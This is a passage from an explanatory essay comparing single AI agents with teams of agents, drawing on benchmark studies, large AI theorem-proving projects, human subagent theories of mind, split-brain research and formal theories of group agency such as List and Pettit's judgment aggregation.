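Tran and Kiela discount the first column because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was clearly ahead on average, but at 10,000 three of the teams had almost caught up. The single agent also used far fewer of the tokens available to it. So the better team designs were capable but inefficient, and even a large budget didn't put them ahead on average. Debate sometimes beat the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, for example, it scored 47.0% on the harder set of questions, compared with 41.9%.

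Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message that one agent writes from *C* for another. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. An agent with the full context could always write the same message to itself and answer from that, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

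This applies to an agent that makes perfect use of its context, and real models don't. To find out when a team would do better, Tran and Kiela damaged the context and compared the single agent with the sequential team. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead. At 70%, the team was clearly better, perhaps because working in separate steps filtered out some of the noise. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead, but the team never overtook it.

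The theorem also says little about teams whose members hold data they can't share, because then no single agent has the full context.

The single agent and the team often failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly and the sequential team answered 337, including 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find the answer and sometimes led it to a wrong one. On 23 of the questions that only the single agent got right, the team mentioned the correct answer in its reasoning but gave a different one. A judge that always chose the correct answer when either system gave it would have got 461 questions right, so a good judge would help more than extra solvers.

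### Which tasks suit a team?

Those questions required only text and reasoning. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks in which agents use tools and respond to what happens, such as browsing the web, repairing software and planning in a game. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same.

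A team with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis. The gain is relative, so if a single agent scored 30%, the team would score about 54%. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. On the planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Each step in such a plan depends on the ones before it. If one agent uses the last of the wood to make a table, another agent's plan to make a door no longer works. The agents also shared a fixed budget and used part of it to explain themselves to each other.

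How much errors grow in a team of agents depends on how the team is organised. Kim and colleagues found that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and simply pooled their results, but by a factor of 4.4 when an orchestrator checked the results before combining them.

Earlier findings on multi-agent systems were more favourable. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reported effective collaboration among more than a thousand agents. One likely reason for the difference is that most early studies used short, self-contained problems. If five agents answer the same short question, a vote can remove one agent's mistake. In a longer task, other agents may act on a mistake before anyone notices it.

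A single agent's performance was the strongest predictor of whether a team would help. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tended to make performance worse. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in Nature Machine Intelligence, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that such a threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of further tests on two coding benchmarks. They call it a practical rule rather than a universal principle. Their full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they held back for testing.

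If the threshold is real, a team's advantage on any task is temporary, because better models will eventually do the task well enough alone. Teams may still be useful, since people give better models harder tasks, and on those a single agent may be below the threshold again.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, identifies 14 types of failure. According to Imas and colleagues' summary of the results, teams of agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because the agents worked at cross purposes, lost details when handing over work or checked results badly. Some of these failures happen only in teams, since an agent working alone can't misunderstand another agent. But we can't tell from these failure rates whether a single agent would have done better on the same tasks.

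### More agents or longer thinking?

A developer with more computing power can run more agents or let one agent think for longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compared the two in *Swarm scaling* (2026). He used a formula that economists apply to human research, in which *n* workers make progress *n*^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles the speed. If λ is lower, the workers get in each other's way and the speed less than doubles. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for people. At 0.6, ten agents work about four times as fast as one, and a hundred work about sixteen times as fast.

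Imas and colleagues, citing Ord and a second study, report that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of having one agent reason for longer. They note that this understates the value of a team when time is short, because several agents can work at the same time, while a single agent has to reason one step after another.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that larger teams mainly save time. Understanding AI reports that the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to 10. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam similarly concludes from several experiments that extra agents help a team solve many problems faster but do much less to help it solve harder ones.

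Very large groups can do worse than smaller ones. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard devised a game in which each agent sees only part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. This gives a team an obvious advantage over a single agent, but NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that average accuracy peaked at 16 agents. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* explains that smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members reinforced each other's guesses.

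The best evidence that teams of AI agents do more than save time comes from a paper that Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released in September 2026. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and computing power, and only a team completed one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. The study covered only a few examples.

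### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The run took 88 hours, according to Naam. Asked about the result on the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," and gave most of the credit to the unreleased model. Imas and colleagues apply his estimate to recent breakthroughs in general, but Understanding AI reports that he was talking about the Navier–Stokes result.

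Brown didn't know whether the problem needed 10,000 agents. He thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, as Ord estimates, 10,000 agents work between 100 and 630 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed between one and six years to do the same work. This calculation is rough, since Ord's figures are for a different model and may not hold for so large a team. But it shows how Brown could be right about the credit even if a single agent would have taken too long to be useful.

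What people contributed is harder to determine. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used AI to solve three closely related problems. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours of progress elsewhere, and its solution took the same broad approach as theirs. Buckmaster wrote that "almost nobody" else was working on that approach. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, complained in *A Modest Proposal* that OpenAI had given no information about how its agents reached the result. He proposed that mathematicians who use AI agents describe their methods as experimental scientists do.

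### The other mathematical teams

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. The agents were presumably all instances of Claude, with different assignments rather than different training. Andrew Wiles had found the essential argument in the 1990s, so the agents had to put known mathematics into a form a computer could check.

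According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of the company's AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical symmetries, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed the agents, which worked from mathematicians' existing proof and exposed errors in it, most of them minor. It is not clear whether the agents all ran on one model.

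In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the AI agents behind the proof used an internal version of Gemini 4 and that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them. The agents were therefore copies of one model, and Pagano was the only participant with clearly different training.

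Teams of AI agents are unusually well suited to writing computer-checked proofs. An existing proof divides the work into hundreds of smaller results, which many agents can work on at once. A program checks the proof of each result, so later results can't rely on a faulty proof. This removes most of the errors that multiplied in the teams Kim and colleagues studied. Human direction still matters, partly because the program can't check whether a valid proof is of the intended theorem, so agents can waste weeks on a wrongly stated definition.

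These successes show that teams can finish very large projects, but not that one agent couldn't. To test that, researchers would have to give a single agent the same total computing power and as much time as it needed. Even if the agent succeeded, it might take several years to produce a checked proof that a team finished in 11 days, and by then the proof may no longer be useful.

### Where would general ability appear first?

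The evidence suggests that the first AGI is more likely to come from a single general model, running as many copies, than from the patchwork of specialists that Tomašev and colleagues describe. A mixed team does better only while its members have different weaknesses, and training can remove those weaknesses from a general model. In the example from Imas and colleagues, the coder and writer lose their lead once the general model improves from 4 to just over 5 at both tasks. The specialists also have to beat many copies of the general model, not just one.

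This wouldn't hold for work that depends on private data or equipment. A group of specialists could also be the first general intelligence if general models remained bad at some necessary skill that a narrower system had mastered. The mathematical projects aren't an example of this, because the agents known to have worked together ran on the same model, and people supplied the proofs or the guidance.

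A team of copies could still reach AGI before one copy working alone. People routinely complete projects that take months and involve many separate pieces of work. One agent might lose track of such a project, while twenty copies might finish it by dividing up the work and checking each other's results.

How well copies of a model work together depends partly on the model itself. Brown told interviewers that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and rewards them for achieving goals together. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick writes that he had expected people to have to design teams of agents as carefully as companies, but the agents learned to organise their own work. Coordination, like planning before it, seems to be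 becoming a skill that models learn instead of something people design for them.

Tests of one agent at a time would miss this ability. Imas and colleagues recommend measuring how output grows with the number of identical copies while keeping computing power per copy fixed. A developer that wanted to know whether it had built an AGI would have to test its model in teams as large as its customers could afford to run.

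## Is the human mind made of agents?

Kulveit and Herd both used the human mind to support their forecasts, but they disagree about whether it is useful to treat the mind's parts as agents. Herd rejected the idea and traced it to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, but Minsky meant something much weaker by "agent" than Kulveit does.

### Minsky's mindless agents

Minsky wanted to explain how intelligence could arise from unintelligent parts. *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the mind as many small processes, which he called agents, each doing something too simple to require thought. In an early section, *The World of Blocks*, a child builds a tower. The agent in control, Builder, activates another agent, Add, to put one more block on top. Add uses other agents to find a block, grasp it and move the arm without hitting the tower.

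Minsky insisted that none of these agents could be intelligent. A theory that explained a mind by putting smaller minds inside it would be like the nineteenth-century chess "machine" with a person hidden inside. If an agent had to do anything complicated, Minsky replaced it with a group of simpler ones. In *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), Push Singh compares a typical agent to a subroutine in a computer program and warns against taking "society" too literally because, unlike general-purpose humans, Minsky's agents are highly specialised.

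Minsky called a group of agents an "agency" when it is viewed from outside as one thing that does a job. From outside, Builder appears to know how to build towers, though inside it consists only of switches that turn one another on and off. So Minsky's agents are components that fail Dennett's test, and only his agencies might pass it.

Some of the agencies do sound like agents in the stronger sense. Singh quotes an unpublished 1976 draft by Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert, which refers to "sub-persons" and proposes that when people argue with themselves, the participants really exist. In the published book, the section *Conflict* introduces Wrecker, which likes knocking towers down and may put Builder to work to have something to smash. If the two disagree for long about whether the tower is high enough, the dispute weakens Play-with-Blocks, the agent above them both, and Eat or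 Sleep may take control. This predicts that a child who can't decide what to do with a tower will soon leave it to get a snack. But the prediction follows from how the agents are connected and doesn't require working out what Wrecker believes.

Another of Minsky's examples is harder to dismiss. He was getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and his anger kept him working. He thought his agency for Work had exploited Anger to stop Sleep. Work had to use a trick, he argued, because evolution had removed the direct connections between them. A person who could simply switch off sleep or hunger would soon die.

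This example doesn't show that Work is an agent, even though Work seems to want something and to find a way around an obstacle. A single agent who wanted to finish the problem, and knew that deciding to be alert doesn't work, would have done the same thing. The example is, however, good evidence that people have limited control over their own minds.

### Sotala's robot

The writer Kaj Sotala makes a more detailed case for subagents in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019). Internal Family Systems is a form of psychotherapy that treats a person's mind as a family of parts. Sotala twice dismissed it as nonsense before finding that it predicted things he had already noticed in himself. To persuade other sceptics, he designed an imaginary robot.

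The robot learns by trial and error, so it needs protection against errors that would destroy it. A fear model stores the situations that came before past damage and raises an alarm when the robot meets a similar one. A "manager" learns what tends to set off the alarm and steers the robot away from it. Once the alarm has started, a "firefighter" uses any available means to stop it, including distraction. These subagents and an ordinary planner all send proposals to a shared workspace, which holds one at a time. At each step the robot picks a proposal at random, with each proposal's chance proportional to its votes. The robot performs an action only if the intention to do it stays in the workspace for several steps.

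Suppose the intention to cook breakfast has 6 of the 10 votes and must be picked three times in a row. The chance of this in any three steps is 0.6³, or about 22%. If a manager that avoids the stove adds 5 votes for something else, cooking has 6 of 15 votes, and the chance falls to 0.4³, or about 6%. The manager can cast these votes for a daydream, without bringing up the stove. Sotala also gives the robot a narrator, which describes everything the robot does as the work of a single "I". The narrator can't see who voted for what, so it records only that the robot is sometimes forgetful.

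Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* applies the model to people. Sotala explains akrasia, the failure to do what you think best, as disagreement among subagents. His example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to refuse anyone anything. As an adult he agrees to so much that he has no time for himself, so he starts avoiding people who might ask. This isn't enough, and he eventually becomes exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for saying no. Sotala treats each response as a separate protector, a subagent that Eric's mind added to deal with problems the others had left.

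Therapists who use Internal Family Systems ask clients to look for such parts and bargain with them. In an example from *Astral Codex Ten*'s *What Is Going On In IFS?*, a client looks for the part that is sabotaging their relationship and finds a snake called Sabby, who says she has been protecting them from heartbreak. When the client offers Sabby a bargain, they are supposed to find out whether she accepts it rather than decide for her.

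Sotala and several people he knew found the therapy very helpful, but in 2019 he noted that there was little peer-reviewed evidence for it beyond a few pilot studies. Better evidence that it works wouldn't settle much about whether the mind is made of agents. Talking to an imaginary snake might help because it gets a person to think calmly about something painful, whether or not anything in the brain corresponds to the snake. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022), Sotala describes the parts as neurological subroutines that act on their own and need managing, and says they are more than a metaphor but less than the therapy's books suggest.

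Eric's behaviour also has a simpler explanation. People repeat whatever relieves a painful feeling, and quick relief influences them more than later harm. This would account for the agreeing, the avoidance and perhaps even the exhaustion. To improve on this explanation, the subagent model would have to predict something that reinforcement doesn't, for example that Eric would invent a new excuse if his friends stopped accepting the old one. Even that might not be enough, because Eric as a whole wants to avoid requests, and a single agent can have conflicting goals. It is hard to think of any behaviour that would distinguish an agent with conflicting goals from a collection of agents with one goal each.

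Herd objected that such models are more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. This is a report of professional opinion, and he gave no figures. His other objection, that the models are of little use, can be compared with what is known about the brain.

### Specialised regions and a uniform cortex

The brain has specialised parts. In most people, for instance, the language network lies mainly in the left hemisphere. But the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles perception, movement, language and reasoning, has a fairly similar structure throughout. Some researchers in neuroscience and AI believe that it runs largely the same learning algorithm everywhere, and that its regions differ mostly because they receive different inputs.

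This is evidence for parts with different abilities. It doesn't support the idea that these parts have their own goals, since a region that processes speech has no apparent preference about what anyone says.

Drives are a better place to look for goals. They seem to depend heavily on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie beneath the cortex. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that are central to aggression, and others central to nurturing young or seeking company after isolation. But the cells that promote aggression presumably depend on the rest of the brain to recognise an intruder and work out how to reach it. If drives are mostly in one place and knowledge of the world is mostly in another, neither place contains a complete agent, which fits Herd's description well.

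### Competition for control of the body

A person can't eat and run away at the same time, so the brain needs some way to choose. Much of this choosing seems to happen in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In a model that Sotala takes from the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and others, different brain systems send the basal ganglia "bids" for or against an action. Sotala imagines someone eating in a restaurant in Jurassic Park. At first the hunger system's bids succeed, which inhibits the system that responds to threats. When two velociraptors come through the window, the threat system sends a much stronger bid, the hunger system is inhibited instead, and the diner runs.

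Action selection in the basal ganglia looks like an auction among subagents. *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection* (Coizet and Ambroggi, 2024) reports that neuroscientists now widely accept that the basal ganglia help to select actions. According to *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024), a good selection mechanism should favour the competitor with the strongest support, give it full access to the muscles, and keep the losers from interfering.

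The details of how the basal ganglia select actions are less certain. In the traditional model, one pathway through the basal ganglia promotes action and another suppresses it. In newer models, described in *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions* (2025), the two cooperate, with one activating the chosen action while the other inhibits competing actions. Cho, Bolkan and colleagues inhibited each pathway in mice that were accumulating evidence for a decision (*Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, 2025). Under the traditional model, inhibiting one pathway should have raised overall activity in a connected area of cortex, and inhibiting the other should have lowered it. That didn't happen, although the two pathways did have opposite effects on the activity related to the decision.

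None of these findings requires the competitors to be agents. A bid is a signal, and someone who knew how hungry the diner was and how the brain responds to large predators could predict which signal would win. The evidence supports the claim that the mind has competing parts, but things can compete without being agents, as apps on a phone do when they compete for memory.

Research on habits points the same way. Redgrave and colleagues distinguished goal-directed control, in which the brain compares the likely outcomes of actions, from habitual control, in which a cue triggers a response. Practice, predictability and stress all favour habit. A driver can talk on the phone while the road is predictable, but has to switch to goal-directed control when someone steps out in front of the car, and the switch takes time.

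Sotala gives the example of a man who checks his phone whenever he is bored and wishes he didn't. Sotala calls the habit a subagent, though he says that this simplifies drastically. On Redgrave's account the habit doesn't represent any outcome, so it has no goal. The man's conflict with this routine can be just as hard to win as one with another agent, but since he can't negotiate with a routine, he has to change the cue or practise a different response.

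### A shared workspace

Sotala borrowed his robot's workspace from global workspace theory, a leading account of consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised systems process information unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a central workspace that the other systems can use. Someone who consciously smells smoke can describe it, remember the last fire and look for the door, although different systems handle these tasks.

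If the theory is right, the mind has parts separate enough to need a common channel, but they need not be agents. The workspace would be equally useful to a mind with one planner and a hundred tools. Sotala adds the idea that the parts vote or form alliances, which the theory doesn't imply.

Global workspace theory suggests a reason to distrust introspection. If people know their own minds mostly through what reaches the workspace, they could feel like a single agent whether or not their minds were made of many. People whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected provide some evidence of this.

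### One agent or two in a split brain?

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere mainly receives touch from the opposite hand and sight from the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left can speak. If such a patient holds a comb in the left hand, out of sight, they typically can't name it. But a patient told to use the object will run it through their hair, according to Michael Miller, a neuroscientist quoted by UC Santa Barbara.

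Roger Sperry, who began this research, had concluded from earlier work on animals that each separated hemisphere has its own "independent mental sphere", as The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome* recounts. Experiments on people seemed to support this. When researchers showed the word "Texas" to the right hemisphere of a patient called Joe, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he couldn't explain why. In another experiment, only Joe's right hemisphere saw a digit. His left hemisphere guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the correct digit.

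Yet split-brain patients behave quite normally in daily life and report feeling unchanged. In 2017 the psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues argued that the operation doesn't create two conscious perceivers, according to the University of Amsterdam's *split brain does not lead to split consciousness*. The patient they tested was better at matching pictures on the left and naming them on the right, but answering aloud, with the left hand or with the right made no difference. If each hemisphere were an independent agent in charge of its own hand, the choice of hand should have mattered a lot.

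Researchers from both sides of the dispute, including Pinto, then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that the operation largely divides perception while the control of action stays unified under certain conditions, but they disagreed about why control stays unified. Information may cross through deeper structures that surgeons leave intact, each hemisphere may have some control over both arms, or one hemisphere may pick up cues from the other, such as a tiny movement of the face. They concluded that the evidence could not show whether a patient has one conscious mind or two.

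The most recent patients look more divided. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people with a completely severed corpus callosum. The experimenter touched a finger and asked the patient to indicate the same place, either on that hand or on the other one. The patients got 36 of 38 trials right with the same hand, but only 7 of 41 with the other. One patient, TJ, insisted that she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, although she could use that hand perfectly well to show where it had been touched. When she failed to arrange coloured blocks into patterns with her right hand, she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then completed most of the patterns quickly with her left hand.

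TJ's explanation is much like what the narrator in Sotala's robot would produce. She gave a reason for her hand's failure even though the part of her brain that could speak had no information about the cause. This supports Sotala's claim that a mind can describe itself as unified without having access to everything it does.

A fourth patient, BT, had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum left. He did well on every test, including 10 out of 10 on touch between hands. Bekir and colleagues had expected that he could combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt. They tested him about six years after surgery, so his brain had had time to reorganise around the remaining fibres.

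These results are strong evidence that the two hemispheres can work separately, but weaker evidence that they are two agents. Naming objects and locating touches shows what each hemisphere knows, not whether the two want different things. de Haan and colleagues propose a better test. A patient would choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while researchers used a scanner to read each hemisphere's answer. Two hemispheres choosing independently and at random would agree about a quarter of the time. Even two agents would probably agree more often than that, because the hemispheres share a lifetime of preferences.

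Even if a split brain contains two agents, an ordinary brain may not. BT's case suggests that a modest connection can be enough to make the hemispheres function as one. The hemispheres also aren't much like the subagents in Sotala's model. Each hemisphere can perceive, remember and act across a wide range of situations, while a protector is supposed to have one narrow concern.

### What carries over to AI

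On this evidence, Herd is closer to the truth about the ordinary human mind. The mind has many parts, some of which compete, but the descriptions that best predict behaviour mostly concern signals, habits and connections. Kulveit's comparison with the mind therefore gives little support to the idea that an AGI's parts will be agents, although the subagent model may still help people think about their own conflicts. The comparison also gives Herd's forecast less support than one might expect, because AI systems differ from brains in at least two important ways.

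Engineers can copy and replace the components of an AI system, unlike those of a brain. No region of the brain could do the whole person's job, so Minsky could require every agent to be simpler than the mind it belonged to. A language model agent breaks this rule whenever it starts a helper that runs on the same model. The helper is part of the system, but it could often have done the entire task itself. Evidence that the brain's specialised parts aren't agents therefore has little bearing on whether such a helper is one.

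Copying also makes the question easier to test. Researchers can run an AI system a thousand times from the same starting point, swap the model behind one component, and see whether that component still finds new ways to reach the same result. They can't do this with Eric, because they can't restart his adult life with one protector removed.

The other difference is that engineers write the scaffold, whereas the brain's connections came from evolution and learning. After sixty years of research, neuroscientists still disagree about how the two halves of a split brain exchange information. In an AI system, engineers decide which messages components can send each other, and can record them. They can also settle conflicts by rule, without anything like bidding, so that a checking step can block an action however highly the planner rates it. They can add the kind of direct off switch that Minsky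 thought evolution had removed. All this applies only to the scaffold. Engineers did not write the connections inside the trained model, so the comparison with a brain is closer there.

The best human parallel for a helper may be a brain hemisphere after surgery. Both are capable systems that lack information available to the rest of the system, as Claude Code's planning helper lacks the user's project instructions. BT's recovery suggests that whether such a system is better described as one agent or two could depend on how much information passes between its parts. Engineers can test this by giving the helper the full conversation, a short summary or only its task, and checking at each setting whether a single set of beliefs and goals still predicts what the system does.

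## Can agents made of agents be described mathematically?

An experiment on one AI system can show whether it behaves like one agent or several. With a good theory, researchers could predict when a group of agents makes up a larger agent and how the members fare inside it. Kulveit considers the lack of such a theory a critical gap in AI safety and sets three requirements that the theory must meet.

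A theory of agents made of agents must use the same kind of mathematical object at every level. If it represents an employee as an agent, it must represent the company as an agent too, so that the company can belong to something larger, such as a trade association. It must also be able to describe real cases, including conflicts between levels and wishes that one level has about another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Finally, its objects must represent intention, through something like beliefs and goals. A diagram of nested boxes would meet the first requirement but not the last, because it wouldn't show what each agent believes or wants.

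### What existing theories leave out

Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two firms that compete on price. Kulveit told Filan that he knows of nothing as good for the relationship between a firm and the people in it. Social choice theory describes how voting and other methods combine members' preferences into a group decision, but it offers no easy way to express what the group wants from its members. The result of a vote is also usually something like a contract, which isn't an agent and can't itself vote.

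Kulveit uses cults to show why the missing half matters. Cults seem wrong because their members lose agency to the group, until they act a little like robots carrying out its strategy. But the members approve of what they are doing, and each member's utility function would match the cult's goals, so a search for conflicting preferences alone would find none. A good theory would distinguish a cult from a happy family, whose members can do more because they belong to it.

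In a market, influence runs both ways, since traders set prices and prices affect traders. Kulveit likes this feature but doubts that buying and selling can represent enough of the interactions between a whole and its parts. Allowing traders even a few private deals outside the market changes how the market behaves. Parts with less computing power might also be outbid every time, much as a person's wish to rest might always lose to their ambition.

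Another candidate is Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's method of dividing a situation into an agent and its environment. Its objects have no goals, so it can't represent a cult's wish for more devoted members.

### Active inference

Kulveit has more hope for active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston. It builds on the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes along mainly the errors. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it. Active inference adds that the brain can also act to make the prediction come true. Suppose I predict that I'll be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but my hand is empty. I can either give up the prediction or pick up the cup.

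On this theory, a goal is a prediction that the system won't give up. Evolution seems to have fixed our expectation of a normal body temperature, so someone who is cold can't get rid of the prediction error by learning to expect the cold. Over time they learn to expect to wear a sweater when they go out, and this expectation leads them to pick one up. Without fixed expectations, the system would only try to make its surroundings more predictable.

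Filan objected that a belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire should lead the agent to change the world. Kulveit answered that the brain can treat the desired future state as given and infer what the muscles are most likely to be doing on the way to it. The muscles then follow that inference.

The theory nearly meets the first requirement, because it expresses almost everything as one kind of thing, roughly a belief. It might also help with the second, since we could describe a company's wish for loyal staff as an expectation about another level that resists change. But Kulveit doesn't claim that the mathematics can describe hierarchical agency yet. He compares it to quantum physics in the 1920s, when people were still working out which formulations were equivalent.

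As Richard Ngo understands active inference, it has no account of goals that compete strategically inside one agent. Two people who want different things can bargain or bluff, but the theory assumes that the goals within one person cooperate. This gives the individual a special status that groups and parts don't share, whereas Ngo wants a "scale-free" theory, one that applies equally to parts, individuals and groups.

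### Would a formula hold up better than words?

Herd doubted that a single formalism was the right aim. He pointed out that in economics, politics and psychology, mathematics describes parts of a system, but people understand the whole by combining many tools. He worried that the culture of AI alignment biases its most committed people towards formal approaches.

Kulveit replied that his problem differs from a typical one in psychology because he wants to specify how an AI's values should change over time. He thinks a formal specification would survive increases in intelligence better than one in ordinary language. For example, to make a model predict text well, we could tell it to minimise a formula for the distance between two probability distributions, or we could ask it to make what it reads "less surprising and unexpected" and reward it for doing so. The second method relies on the model's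 understanding of "surprising", which may shift under heavy training. Developers already train for honesty in roughly this way, with an AI judging the answers. Kulveit thought in 2024 that this worked mostly because the training was fairly shallow, and that much more of it would give pathological results.

The argument is convincing for surprise, which has a standard definition in terms of probabilities, but less so for the concepts Kulveit cares about most. He wants to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, or for values to evolve fairly. A formula for kindness would have to refer to the parts and to what is good for them, and someone or something would still have to identify both in a real network. If a model did that, its concept of "part" could drift just as its concept of "kind" could.

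Kulveit also compares the present to the time before game theory. People knew a great deal about cooperation and conflict from war, gambling and board games, but few would have expected mathematics to unify that knowledge. The comparison shows that Herd's doubt could prove wrong, but it also partly supports him, because economists and strategists still combine game theory's precise language for threats and defection with history, psychology and much else.

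### Three judges and one inconsistent court

Long before this exchange, philosophers had asked when a group counts as an agent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) begins with an example from legal scholarship. A court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, but its three judges disagree about the facts.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
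|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other. The court holds that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, but also that the defendant isn't liable. This can happen because different pairs of judges make up the majorities on contract and breach, and only Judge 3 belongs to both.

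The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no method of combining consistent individual views can meet three conditions and always produce group views that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. The method would have to accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat all members equally, and treat all propositions alike, so that the group's view on each proposition depends only on the members' views on it.

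Groups therefore have to give something up. They can give one member the final word, as many companies do with their directors. They can discuss the matter until their views are similar enough for majority voting to work. They can demand a larger majority. With *k* propositions, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes guarantees consistency. In the court *k* is 3, so all three judges would have to agree, and this court would decide nothing. Or they can vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. The court would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree.

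A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each point, so if the group votes on each point separately, it will decide to make the sacrifice.

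List and Pettit (2005) concluded in *Group agency and supervenience* that we can't generally work out a rational group's view on a proposition from its members' views on that proposition alone. We also need their views on related propositions. The group's views still depend entirely on its members. But two groups whose members hold the same views, person for person, can reach opposite verdicts if one votes on premises and the other on conclusions, which is a reason to treat a group as having views of its own.

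Critics of group agency reply that members vote strategically. If Judge 1 knows that the court votes on premises, and wants the defendant to go free, the judge can vote that the contract is invalid. The court will then hold that there was no contract, although two of its judges believe there was one. To explain this ruling, we need to know what Judge 1 was trying to do, and treating the court as a single reasoner would hide that. Kulveit could accept the criticism, because he wants to consider both the group and its members.

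The result also applies to AI systems that vote. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes teams of language models in which an orchestrator combines its subagents' outputs, for example by voting. If three AI reviewers voted separately on whether a software change worked, whether it was safe and whether to release it, the team could decide that the change worked and was safe but still vote against releasing it.

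List and Pettit's theory meets Kulveit's first requirement better than most voting theory does. Both the group and its members have sets of judgments, so a committee can be a member of a larger committee. But the theory represents judgments rather than goals, and it only describes how members influence the group, not how the group influences them.

### Two coin-flippers without a common purpose

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, responded to Kulveit's post with a toy model that treats individuals and groups in exactly the same way. An agent chooses a decision *d*. The world is in some state *w*, and a known process *G* turns the decision and the state into an outcome *o*, possibly with some randomness. We can ascribe intent to the agent if there are beliefs and a utility function *u* for which its actual decision is better than every alternative. That is, the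 decision must be the only one that maximises

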